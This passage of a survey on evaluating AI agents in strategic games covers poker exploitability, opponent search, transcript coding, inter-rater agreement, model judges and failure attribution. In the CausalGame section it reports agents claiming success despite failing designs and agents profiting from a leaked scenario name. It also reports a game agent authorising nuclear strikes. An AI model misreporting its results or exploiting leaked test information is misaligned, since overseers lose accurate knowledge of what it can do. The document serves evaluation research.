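Provost and colleagues also read the models' explanations for their moves. GPT-5.3, the best model, misread about 2 percent of its hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they had the same suit. With the ace of hearts and the six of spades, for example, it raised partly because of the hand's "strong suited playability". GPT-4 made cruder errors. It once saw three fives among the shared cards and concluded that both players had five of a kind.

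Provost and colleagues take the suit errors as evidence that models struggle to keep track of the game's state. The notation may have contributed to these errors. The prompt wrote that hand as "Ah6s", where the "s" means spades, but poker players write "A6s" for an ace and a six of the same suit. In all five suit errors the paper prints, the second card is a spade. Rerunning some hands with the suits spelled out would test this explanation. Provost and colleagues think misreadings explain only part of the gap between the models and GTO Wizard AI.

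#### Mistakes of value and mistakes of frequency

The models also randomised too little. When GPT-5.3 was in the big blind and faced a raise, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An attentive opponent would know that a re-raise meant a very strong hand.

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is an action that is never used in equilibrium play and that loses chips against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that is used in equilibrium play but that the agent takes too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, every mistake is a frequency mistake.

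A simplified poker hand shows why testing against a fixed opponent can't reveal mistakes in how often an agent takes an action. Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and the agent may bet 1 more. The agent has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise, and the opponent's hand beats only the worthless one. In equilibrium, the agent bets all its strong hands and bluffs with half its worthless ones, and the opponent calls half the time. A strong hand then wins 2 chips when the opponent calls and 1 when the opponent folds, or 1.5 on average. A bluff wins 1 or loses 1 equally often, so it averages zero, the same as giving up.

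Suppose the agent never bluffs. Against the equilibrium opponent it still averages 0.75 chips a hand. But an opponent who notices can fold to every bet, and the agent's average falls to 0.5. An agent that always bluffs has the same problem, since the opponent can call every time.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark's scores include only mistakes of value. GPT-5.3's measured loss of about 16 ± 6 big blinds per 100 hands is therefore a lower bound on its exploitability, which is probably higher. Provost and colleagues call the models "likely highly exploitable" because their play is so predictable, but they didn't build an opponent to exploit it. Such an opponent would need to learn from earlier hands, as the poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does.

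### What predictable play costs

Two other studies measured how predictable models are in games with known equilibria, and they suggest very different costs.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a game in which two players each choose one of two options. One player, the matcher, wants the choices to match, and the opponent wants them to differ. The matcher earns 1 unit if the choices differ, 2 if both players pick the second option, and a larger prize if both pick the first. The opponent earns 2 units if the choices differ and 1 if they match. In equilibrium, the matcher picks each option half the time, however large the prize is, because the opponent could exploit any other split.

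When the prize was 8 units, all six models that Foster tested with reasoning, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, chose the first option in 95 to 99.7 percent of their replies as the matcher. People chose it 96 percent of the time in an earlier experiment. An opponent who always picked the second option would earn at least 1.95 units a game against the models, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium. The models would earn at most 1.05, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium.

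Foster also found that an average can make a model look random when it isn't. With a prize of 2 units, the matcher has no reason to favour either option, and Gemma 4 chose whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed each option first in half the prompts, so Gemma 4's overall split was exactly even. An opponent who knew the order of the options could have predicted every move.

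When Foster told models what probabilities to use, a random-number tool helped them follow the instruction closely. In the game itself, most models with the tool were still exploitable, since the tool doesn't help a model that picks the wrong probabilities.

*GENSTRAT* found much smaller losses. It solved 27 of its 50 games and had ten models play 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest models broke even, with a 95 percent interval from −0.24 to +0.28 chips a deal. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal.

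As the poker example shows, an agent can break even against an equilibrium player while still choosing actions at the wrong frequencies. The researchers therefore took situations where equilibrium play is random and gave each model the same prompt ten times. None of the models matched the equilibrium's mix of actions. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all ten times in 91 percent of these situations.

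They then calculated how much a best-responding opponent could gain from this, assuming the model played perfectly everywhere else. The gain was about 0.02 chips a deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 on average against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. These amounts are small, since players in these games typically stake several chips on a deal.

This result need not conflict with what Provost and colleagues inferred. Both studies found that models randomise too little, and Foster's game shows that how much they lose by this depends heavily on the payoffs. *GENSTRAT* could measure this loss only in games small enough to solve, which excluded most of its hardest games. No-limit hold'em is far larger, with four rounds of betting and bets of almost any size, so a predictable early bet can reveal information that the opponent uses for the rest of the hand.

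The *GENSTRAT* calculation also leaves out what an opponent could gain from the model's other mistakes. In the poker matches, the best model lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands from those mistakes alone, and an adaptive opponent could exploit both kinds together. The evidence therefore supports calling the top models hard to exploit only in small betting games. How exploitable they are in full poker is unknown, except that GTO Wizard AI's winnings give a lower bound.

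### Training and writing opponents

Some researchers have trained opponents directly against language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used repeated games in which players can gain by cooperating but are tempted not to, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with its name and usual labels removed. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each only for its own payoff, and the models learned to be greedy. Models trained this way could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running at low reasoning effort, because it cooperated too readily.

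Piche and colleagues also trained an agent to cooperate but punish greed. When they kept this agent fixed and trained a greedy opponent against it, the opponent learned to cooperate. This is better evidence of robustness than a win against an existing opponent, because the opponent had a chance to adapt. These games aren't zero-sum, though, so an opponent's high payoff doesn't by itself mean that it exploited the agent. Evaluators should therefore report both sides' payoffs.

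Repeating the search during training can show whether an agent is getting harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against saved versions of Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing itself. The opponents earned about 1.0 units a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The later figure is only a lower bound on what an opponent could earn, since a better search might have found a stronger one.

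Further training can also make an agent easier to exploit. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) reports an exploitability score for two models at three stages of training. In one negotiation game, Gemma 4's score rose from 0.06 to 6.03 after fine-tuning on examples, then fell to 0.14 after training designed to reduce it. In an auction, fine-tuning lowered Gemma 4's score to zero, but only because the model bid so cautiously that it gave up profit. Evaluators therefore need to report an agent's average payoff alongside its exploitability score.

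Writing an opponent by hand takes far fewer resources. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested language model buyers against sellers prompted to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse nearly every offer. A buyer trained for negotiation still made a profit against all three, though its score fell from about 0.7 against the begging seller to about 0.1 against the stubborn one. General-purpose models did worse. Three prompts can reveal a weakness, but a hostile seller could try many other tactics.

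### A Werewolf player who wants to lose the vote

Researchers can also look for a weakness by changing one player's goal. In ordinary Werewolf, voting out whoever seems most suspicious is a good habit for villagers. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, in which case everyone else loses, including the werewolves.

Each game had six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester, with one model playing all ten roles. Mittal ran 60 games in June 2026 or earlier with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, all old models by then. The Jester won 55 percent of the games, the villagers 37 percent and the werewolves 8 percent. In 60 to 70 percent of GPT-4.1's games, the werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day, although their prompt included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

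To check whether the Jester caused this, Mittal replaced it with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play again. The villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35 percent of matching games with the Jester (95 percent interval, 19 to 54 percent). So the same model can look perfect or poor as a villager, depending on whether a simple habit is enough to win.

Mittal argues that the werewolves should have suspected the Jester. They know who the other werewolf is, so any other player who looks like a werewolf may well be the Jester. But the conversation may have contained few clues. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts and guessed the roles, it identified the Jester only 25 percent of the time, no better than picking one of the four roles at random. The werewolves probably failed to recognise the Jester, and voting out a suspicious-looking villager would have helped them.

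The experiment also included a simple kind of search. In half the games, a model wrote down lessons after each game for the next Jester to read. With lessons, the Jester's wins out of ten games rose from three to seven for DeepSeek and from four to six for Llama, but fell from seven to six for GPT-4.1. Ten games were too few to tell whether the search was working. In a larger rerun with GPT-4.1 that also shuffled which player had which role, the Jester's wins rose from 20 of 32 games without lessons to 28 of 30 with them.

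These results show that an agent's perfect record in ordinary Werewolf can come from a habit that another player could exploit. They don't measure how exploitable the agent is in ordinary Werewolf, because the Jester changes the rules.

### Running a search

The easiest place to start is the record of matches already played. An evaluator can count how often the agent takes each action in each kind of situation, work out what would beat those habits, and write an opponent that does it. But small samples can suggest habits that don't exist. A player who chooses between two actions with equal probability will split ten choices five and five only about a quarter of the time. The evaluator therefore has to check that the new opponent beats the agent in fresh games.

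Someone other than the agent's developer should lead the search, with help from a strong player of the game. A language model can also help once it has a description of the agent's habits. In *GENSTRAT*, three leading models played against simple programs whose full strategies were in the prompt. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 is the best, they scored between 0.98 and 1.02. Scores above 1 are due to luck. When two of them played with the strategies hidden, they scored 0.81 and 0.71.

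Training an opponent may take far more games, and the cost varies greatly between agents. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands at extra high reasoning, or 38 cents a hand. A million hands would cost about $383,000 at that price and about $14,000 at Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Researchers could save money by training against a cheaper agent and then trying the attack on the expensive one. The adversary trained on KataGo loses to amateurs, but it won 6.1 percent of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, without further training.

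If the evaluator tries many opponents, the one with the highest win rate will look stronger than it is. Suppose 20 candidates each have an even chance of winning any game against the agent, and each plays 50 games. The luckiest will win about 63 percent of its games on average. The evaluator should use one set of games to pick the best candidate and report its win rate from another set.

The evaluator should also check how an opponent beats the agent. An opponent that wins by sending long messages until the agent runs out of tokens has found a fault in the harness, which is worth reporting separately. An opponent that beats everyone may just be a better player, so Wang and colleagues looked for opponents that beat KataGo but lost to ordinary players, a pattern that points to a specific weakness. After any repair, the evaluator has to search again, because replaying the old attack tests only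 whether the agent can now stop that attack.

A failed search shows that one searcher, with a certain budget and access to the agent, found nothing, but it doesn't put an upper limit on exploitability. Go players had used KataGo heavily for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. A report of a failed search should therefore state who searched, how many games they played, what they could see of the agent, which kinds of opponent they tried and how well the best one did.

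A failed search for an opponent that beats the agent is stronger evidence that the agent is robust if the same search can find a weakness known to exist. To test this, the evaluator can plant a flaw, such as never bluffing, in a copy of the agent and run the search on the copy without telling the searchers what the flaw is. If they miss it, their failure to beat the original agent is very weak evidence that it is robust.

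## Reading transcripts and counting failures

When an agent keeps losing to an opponent, reading a few transcripts usually suggests a reason, but that reason may come from whichever game was most memorable. To find out how common an error is and whether it is associated with losing, an evaluator has to choose transcripts by a rule, define the error and count how often it occurs.

### One nuclear strike

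In the strategy game series *Civilization*, players build an empire over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways, including through science, culture or conquest. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (LW, 2026) describes a game of *Civilization VI* in which an agent was well ahead when it noticed that French culture had spread across the map. By LW's account, all the agent's peaceful countermeasures failed. It built two nuclear devices and destroyed the city of Toulouse on turn 305, but France still won.

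The next day a news site, The Monexus (2026), wrote that the benchmark tests whether a losing AI treats a nuclear first strike as an option, and that "In run after run, the answer was yes." LW's story described one strike. It shows that an agent with this harness can end up using nuclear weapons, but calculating a rate also requires the number of games in which the agent could have used them and didn't.

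*To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of *Civilization V*, comes closer to giving a rate. Its data come from the benchmark introduced in *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). (LW's benchmark for *Civilization VI* has the same name.) In the *Civilization V* benchmark, the model sets policy and ordinary game code moves the units. One policy is willingness to use nuclear weapons, set on a scale from 0 to 100 and starting at 50. Chen, Cheng and colleagues searched 1,200 records, each covering one model's play in one game, and found 72 episodes in which the model chose 100.

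That is an authorisation rate of about 6 per 100 records. A setting of 100 lets the game code launch a weapon whenever its tactical conditions are met, so an authorisation may not lead to a launch. The denominator is also debatable, because players who never came near nuclear technology had little occasion to authorise anything. The rate among players who had the technology is probably higher.

Chen and colleagues then collected 130 tense episodes, in which a model had raised the setting by at least 10 or put it at 80 or more. They had 13 models replay each one from just before the decision. With the original prompt, the models raised the setting by only 0.4 to 7.4 points on average, less than in the original games. Some of that drop would be expected for any models, because the researchers had picked these moments for their large increases. An evaluator who collects the most alarming moments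 from a set of transcripts should likewise expect less extreme behavior on a rerun.

LW's story is more useful as a source of hypotheses. The agent overlooked France because this harness shows it only what it asks for, through 76 tools. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the *Civilization VI* benchmark, measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. The instructions advised agents to check every rival's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the agents did so only every 30 to 75 turns. The paper counted a missed warning when an agent lost without checking in the last 20 turns and a check would have revealed the threat. It found 8 missed warnings in 20 defeats.

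This count has a clear definition and denominator, but it covers only defeats. The agents won 3 of their 23 games, too few to tell whether winning agents check more often. Andrews and colleagues therefore do not claim that more checking would have prevented any of the losses.

### Which transcripts to read

A count that other people can check takes seven steps:

1. Draw a sample of transcripts by a rule fixed in advance.
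2. Read some of them openly, noting whatever goes wrong without trying to sort it.
3. Write a code book, which is a list of error types with definitions.
4. Have two readers label the same transcripts without consulting each other.
5. Measure how far they agree.
6. Revise the definitions that caused disagreement, and test the new ones on fresh transcripts.
7. Label the full sample and count, stating the denominator.

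Reading only losses is the quickest way to discover what kinds of error an agent makes, but it can't show whether an error is related to losing. For example, an agent might abandon its own plan in 60 of 100 losses and in 54 of 100 wins. Someone who read only the losses might conclude that this error explains them, because they wouldn't know that it is almost as common in wins.

| | Lost | Won | Share won |
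|---|---|---|---|
| Agent abandoned its plan | 60 | 54 | 47% |
| Agent kept to its plan | 40 | 46 | 53% |

The error is 6 percentage points more common in losses, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to +20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. If the error had appeared in only 18 of the wins, the agent would have won 23 percent of the games with the error and 67 percent without it, and it would be worth testing whether the error causes losses.

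A random sample of all games is the right choice for estimating how common an error is. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen transcripts contain the error, the 95 percent interval for its rate is 13 to 29 percent. But a random sample is a poor way to compare wins with losses when either is rare. If an agent wins 90 percent of its games, a sample of 100 transcripts will include only about ten losses.

To compare how often an error appears in losses and in wins, the evaluator can pair each loss with a win against the same opponent, from the same seat and, where possible, from the same deal or starting position. Pairing prevents a strong opponent or a bad seat from producing a spurious link between the error and the result. Because the paired sample has equal numbers of wins and losses, the evaluator needs to weight the two error rates by the agent's actual shares of wins and losses to estimate how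 often it makes the error overall. If an error appears in 60 percent of losses and 18 percent of wins, it appears in 39 percent of the paired sample. An agent that wins 80 percent of its games makes the error in 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 18, or about 26 percent of them.

Game length can also create a false link between an error and losing. Suppose an agent makes some error on 2 percent of its moves, regardless of how the game is going. The error will appear at least once in 55 percent of 40-move games and 33 percent of 20-move games. If the agent's losses tend to be longer than its wins, the error will appear in a larger share of the losses and seem to cause them. Counting errors per move, or comparing games only up to the same turn, avoids this.

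Readers who know that the agent lost tend to find a reason for the loss. The evaluator can reduce this bias by cutting off each transcript before the result is clear and mixing wins with losses. Some bias will remain, since a skilled reader can often guess who is winning.

### Writing the code book

Notes from open reading are usually too vague to count. For Connect Four, "doesn't see threats" might become this definition: "*Missed block.* The opponent could win on its next move, the agent had a legal move that would have prevented this, and the agent played something else. Positions with two separate threats don't count, because no single move can stop both." The definition also determines the denominator, the number of turns on which a block was both necessary and possible. A program can find all of those turns, so readers can concentrate on errors that require judgement, such as believing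 an implausible claim in Werewolf.

A precise definition can still group different behaviors together. Andrews and colleagues had agents keep a diary of their plans, with entries such as "Found second city", and checked whether the agents carried them out within ten turns. A plan scored 1 if executed, 0.5 if partly executed and 0 otherwise. The average score was 57.7 percent. They acknowledge that a forgotten plan and a sensibly abandoned one get the same score. A separate label for plans that new events had made pointless would help, though transcript readers would find it harder to apply.

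Andrews and colleagues chose 35 diary turns from 14 games to cover the early, middle and late stages, but could use only 27 of them. One turn contained no plans, and the labelling model returned unreadable output for seven more turns, six of them written by GPT-5.4. The remaining turns came from 13 games and contained 142 plans. Because they didn't choose the turns at random and most of the lost turns came from one model, Andrews and colleagues describe the result as applying only to these plans. Their confidence intervals also treat every plan as independent, although each turn contributed five on average, so the true uncertainty is larger.

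### Measuring agreement

If two people label the same transcripts and often disagree, their counts depend on who did the reading. The share of labels on which they agree is too generous a measure, because two people labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two readers look for one error in 200 transcripts. The first finds it in 50 and the second in 80, and they agree on 160 transcripts, or 80 percent. If each had assigned the same number of labels at random, we would expect both to mark the error in 0.25 × 0.40 = 10 percent of transcripts and neither to mark it in 0.75 × 0.60 = 45 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 55 percent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55),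 or about 0.56.

The disagreements are more informative than the statistic. In this example, both readers found the error in 45 transcripts, only the first found it in 5, and only the second found it in 35. The second reader is evidently using a looser definition, and by going through those 35 transcripts together, the readers should be able to see which words in the code book to change.

Kappa is especially useful for rare errors. Suppose two readers each mark 5 transcripts out of 100, but only 2 of these are the same. They agree on 94 percent of the transcripts, but chance agreement is 90.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.37. The low kappa reflects their poor agreement about the error itself, since they agree on just two of the eight transcripts in which either of them saw it.

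#### Borrowed code books

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, published in 2025, is a code book of 14 kinds of failure in systems where several language model agents work together. It sorts them into three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Six expert annotators helped develop the categories from seven such systems and more than 200 tasks, through repeated rounds of labelling and comparison. Agreement between annotators reached a kappa of 0.88.

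People who later use a code book may agree less than those who wrote it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a study that reduced the taxonomy to four categories. Three annotators with software backgrounds practised on examples with known labels and then worked independently. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that allows for more than two annotators, was 0.62 for the main category of failure. All three picked the same step as the point of failure in 74 percent of cases, and at least two did in 96 percent.

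The two kappas can't be compared exactly because they come from different transcripts and different formulas, but the gap between them is a good reason for evaluators who borrow a code book to measure agreement again. In *Repair or Resample?*, a fourth annotator then reviewed everything and could overrule the other three. This produced a single set of labels, but the published agreement figures describe the three annotators' labels before that review.

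Readers can agree closely on labels that are wrong. If the code book misstates a rule of the game, readers who follow it carefully will all make the same mistake. Where a program can check a label, as with a missed block, the evaluator should compare the readers' labels with the program's output.

### Letting a model do the reading

A language model can label thousands of transcripts for what it costs to pay a person to read for a few hours. The reliability of the labels depends largely on what the evaluator asks the model.

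Andrews and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the agents' plans and judge whether the agents carried them out. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the plans and agreed with Haiku on 92, for a kappa of 0.87. Whether an agent carried out its plan was a narrow question, and the record of the next ten turns contained the answer. Haiku belongs to the same model family as one of the agents, Claude Opus 4.6, and might have favoured it. Opus scored lowest of the three main models, which is mildly reassuring, but an unbiased judge might have scored it even lower.

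The nuclear study used a more demanding code book. It lists 17 considerations that can appear in a model's reasoning about nuclear weapons, such as diplomatic costs or fear of retaliation, and one text may contain several. Chen and colleagues labelled 20 reasoning traces by hand, then adjusted the prompts and the choice of labelling models until agreement reached 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. On 40 other traces, agreement was 0.768. An evaluator should report agreement on transcripts that were not used to adjust the judge, because adjusting a judge until it matches a set of labels guarantees a good result on those labels.

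The researchers applied the code book only to traces containing words such as "ethic" or "moral", taking 20 traces for each combination of 11 models and 4 prompts. They reweighted the results before estimating how common each consideration was, because models used those words at very different rates. The resulting percentages apply only to traces that mention ethics, and many traces don't.

#### Correcting a count for the labeller's errors

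Chen and colleagues also searched for phrases like "simulation" and "game scenario" to find traces in which a model treated the situation as a game. When they checked samples, they found that the model did so in 72 percent of the traces with such a phrase and 9.5 percent of those without one.

Adding a sentence about ethics to the prompt raised the average share of traces with a keyword from 2.3 to 12.1 percent, about a fivefold increase. If these error rates are the same with and without the sentence, the true share of traces that treat the situation as a game rose from about 11 percent (0.023 × 72 + 0.977 × 9.5) to about 17 percent (0.121 × 72 + 0.879 × 9.5). This increase is much smaller because most of the traces that treat the situation as a game contain none of the keywords.

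The same correction works for a model judge if people have checked some of the transcripts it passed as well as some it flagged. Checking only the flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but not failures the judge missed.

#### Broader questions

Models do worse when they have to diagnose a whole transcript at once. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test in which models read complete debates between agents and assigned error labels directly. The models sometimes recognised broad problems, such as a failure to reach consensus, but were unreliable at identifying specific errors, the turn responsible, and whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake. The researchers therefore kept a more structured process that ties each label to a passage of the transcript.

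Different judges can also give different diagnoses. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three models received the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure, but disagreed about the type of failure. They didn't see the steps that led to each answer, so some of the disagreement probably came from guessing.

When a model labels transcripts, it is safer to ask it one narrow question at a time and have it quote the turn that supports its answer, so that a person can check the label in seconds. Using two models from different companies is also better than using one, though both may miss the same failures.

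### ARC Prize's reading of 160 replays

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI reasoning, used a model to read transcripts on a larger scale. Its test ARC-AGI-3 has 135 handmade puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by acting. The games test planning and learning, but they aren't strategic games because they have only one player.

On 1 May 2026 the foundation published ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays and reasoning traces. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent on the test and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18 percent. The analysts proceeded as follows:

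1. They downloaded the moves and reasoning from every public game by the two models.
2. They wrote out a winning strategy for each game, to serve as the correct answer.
3. They had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare each model's reasoning with that strategy and look for errors.
4. They looked for patterns across games for each model, then compared the models.
5. A person checked the findings by hand.

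Writing the solutions first makes the judge's task much easier, because the judge only has to find where the player's theory differs from the correct one instead of also solving the puzzle.

Both models failed in three main ways. Most commonly, they noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus had learned by its fourth step that one action rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint. The solution was to rotate the bucket and then pour paint to copy a target pattern, but Opus never combined the two actions this way.

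The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as *Breakout*, an arcade game in which the player breaks bricks with a bouncing ball, and used its actions to test moves that made sense only in that game.

In other games, a model passed a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character, when the real mechanism involved matching shapes and pushing them. The wrong theory worked on the first level but failed on the second, and Opus never recovered. Anyone who read only the failed levels would have missed where this error began.

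The models also failed in different ways, which the scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent don't show. Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it confidently, even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, it correctly described the mirrored movement, then compared the game with *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and the Tower of Hanoi. These weaknesses might call for different remedies.

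The comparison has an awkward flaw, which ARC Prize discloses. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the standard test, so the analysts ran it again in an "analysis mode" intended to draw out fuller descriptions of what it thought was happening and what it might try next. Opus's traces came from the standard setup. A model that has to describe its interpretations more explicitly may well list more of them, so the prompt could have produced some of GPT-5.5's apparent indecision. Running Opus in the same mode would have tested this. (Whether a trace reveals the real cause of a move is a further question.)

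ARC Prize also doesn't report how many of the 160 replays contained each type of failure, how often the coding agents were wrong, or how many findings the human checker rejected. The three types are best treated as the product of open reading. They are well illustrated and could go into a code book as they are, but the replays showing each type still need to be counted.

#### What happened to the failures

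Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since risen to the top of the scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning available and condensed long histories. The model solved all six levels of cd82, the game with the bucket, in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level.

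This raises doubts about the diagnosis of cd82. A player that can't see its earlier reasoning may fail to build a theory because it keeps losing its earlier conclusions. In a replay, this would look much like being unable to combine them. But the new result comes from a later model, so it doesn't settle why Opus 4.7 failed.

Better models also closed most of the gap without help from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The failure types from May describe two models that are now well behind, so an evaluator would have to check whether a current model still shows them.

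### Checking the judge against what agents did

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the nuclear study, checked their model judges more thoroughly in *CausalGame*, which is also a single-player test. The agent designs drones by choosing how strongly to protect each of seven parts, and tries to make as many as possible survive their missions. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones.

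The agent sees damage only on drones that return. In the Antenna Trap scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone. Drones with broken antennas are therefore more likely to survive, and most of the survivors have damaged antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna makes the drones less likely to survive. The best designs give the antenna a protection value of 5 or less.

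Three models judged whether each agent's final report explained such mechanisms. Chen and colleagues measured the judges' consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores vary much less between judges than between sessions. The correlation was 0.85 to 0.89 for the use of data, experimental evidence and reflection, but only 0.61 to 0.64 for the three items on causal reasoning, the main subject of the study.

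These figures apply to the average of the three judges. By the standard conversion, a single judge would reach only about 0.35 on causal reasoning, so the published values don't justify using just one. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower values mainly to skewed scores, since 87 to 92 percent of sessions received zero on these items. Skew does lower the statistic, as in the example of the two readers and the rare error. But a judge's decision matters most for the few sessions that received credit, and agreement on hundreds of zeros doesn't show that the judges can identify those sessions.

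The researchers therefore added a check that doesn't depend on any judge. For 504 Antenna Trap sessions, they extracted every design the agent had deployed and searched the sequences for three patterns:

| Pattern in the deployed designs | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| At least one part never had more than two different values | 74.4% |
| Antenna protection came down to 6–10 but never reached 5 | 12.5% |
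| Agent tried an antenna value of 5 or less, then submitted 10 or more | 9.7% |

The last pattern is the clearest error. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 tried an antenna value of 5 and saw 70 percent of its drones survive, then submitted a design with a value of 10. A program can find every such case without interpreting the agent's report.

The most common pattern, which Chen and colleagues call "lock-in", is much weaker evidence. They take it as a sign that agents explore too little. But with seven parts and ten batches, an agent that carefully changed one part at a time would give most parts exactly two values, and the program would count it as locked in. The counting involves no human or model judgement, but it still depends on a judgement about what to count. Comparing how often the pattern occurs in successful and unsuccessful sessions would help to show whether it is an error at all.

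Agents' own reports could not replace the record, because in 39 sessions the agent reported success even though its design's measured survival rate was well below the winning threshold.

Reading the reports also revealed a fault that no rubric covered. Some agents knew a suspicious amount about their scenario, and Chen and colleagues traced this to the game's interface, which exposed the scenario's name. A name like "deployment_zone_trap_env_shift" reveals that there is a trap and that conditions will change before the final test. Among the 13 affected models, between 20 and 62 percent of trials ended with a report that repeated the hidden name, and on those trials access to it raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The researchers removed the name and collected their main results again. This is a reason to keep reading a few transcripts without a code book even after the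 counting has begun.

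## Finding what caused a loss

An agent can make the same error in most of its losses without that error causing any of them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) raises this objection to the usual way of explaining failures, in which a person or a model reads finished transcripts and labels them. These labels can't distinguish what caused a loss from what merely happened during it. To do that, the evaluator has to return to the point where the suspected cause occurred, change only that, and let the same agent play on.

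Researchers rarely restore a working intermediate state and continue the same agent from it. For the same paper, two language models sorted 41 studies of agent failures. One found a single study that did this, and the other found three.

Replays cost money, and a long game has hundreds of moments to replay. Evaluators therefore usually score the moves first, which is cheaper and leaves fewer moments to replay.

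### Scoring each decision

In chess, a strong engine can judge every move. Engines express an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the positions and converted the results into a chance of winning, using the formula of the chess site Lichess:

chance of winning = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) percent

A level position gives 50 percent, and an extra rook, worth about 500 centipawns, gives 86 percent. A move counts as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance by at least 30 percentage points, as a mistake if it lowers it by at least 20, and as an inaccuracy if it lowers it by at least 10. Against an opponent that moved at random, GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31.3 percent of its moves. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2 percent at low reasoning effort and 4.2 percent at medium effort. (These are models from 2025.)

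Whether an error counts as a blunder depends on the position. Losing a rook from a level position lowers the chance of winning from 50 to 14 percent, which is a blunder. If the player is already a rook behind, losing another lowers it from 14 to 2.5 percent, which is an inaccuracy. If the player is 15 pawns ahead, losing a rook lowers it from 99.6 to 97.5 percent, which isn't counted as an error. An agent that spends most of its games in hopeless positions therefore has few opportunities to blunder, so blunder rates are easiest to compare when agents face the same positions.

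The worst move of a lost game may not be the one that decided it. Suppose an agent's chance of winning drops from 60 to 25 percent on move 14, but the opponent misses the best reply and the chance returns to 58. On move 31 it drops from 55 to 30, and this time the opponent makes no more errors. Move 14 caused the bigger drop, but move 31 decided the game, because the agent had recovered almost everything it lost on move 14. An agent can also lose without making any single large mistake. Six moves that each lower its chance of winning by 8 points will take it from 50 percent to 2, though each drop is too small for the move to be labeled an inaccuracy.

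The engine's evaluation also assumes strong play from then on. It may rate a position as winning because of a twelve-move sequence that the agent would never find in full. When the agent goes wrong halfway through, the evaluation drops sharply at that move, although the earlier decision to enter a position it couldn't handle may have caused the loss.

In games with hidden information, a player can lose after a good decision or win after a bad one, so a solver has to evaluate each action against all the cards the opponent might hold. *GENSTRAT* scored 66,306 decisions this way in games small enough to solve. The strongest models chose an optimal action in 98 percent of decisions in the easiest third of the games and 93 percent in the hardest third. For the weakest models, the share fell from 89 to 69 percent. The solver could handle only two of the 16 hardest games, so the figures for the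 hardest third may not be typical.

A decision can cause a loss even when a solver gives it a perfect score. In the game with a jack, a queen and a king described earlier, equilibrium play often bluffs with the jack, so a solver treats those bluffs as sound. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips per bluff against Llama 3.3 70B, which called with the queen every time. GPT-6 Astra's rating in this game was about one chip below average, though it led the overall table. To explain losses like these, an evaluator needs to know how the opponent plays as well as what perfect play would be.

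### Checking the steps before the move

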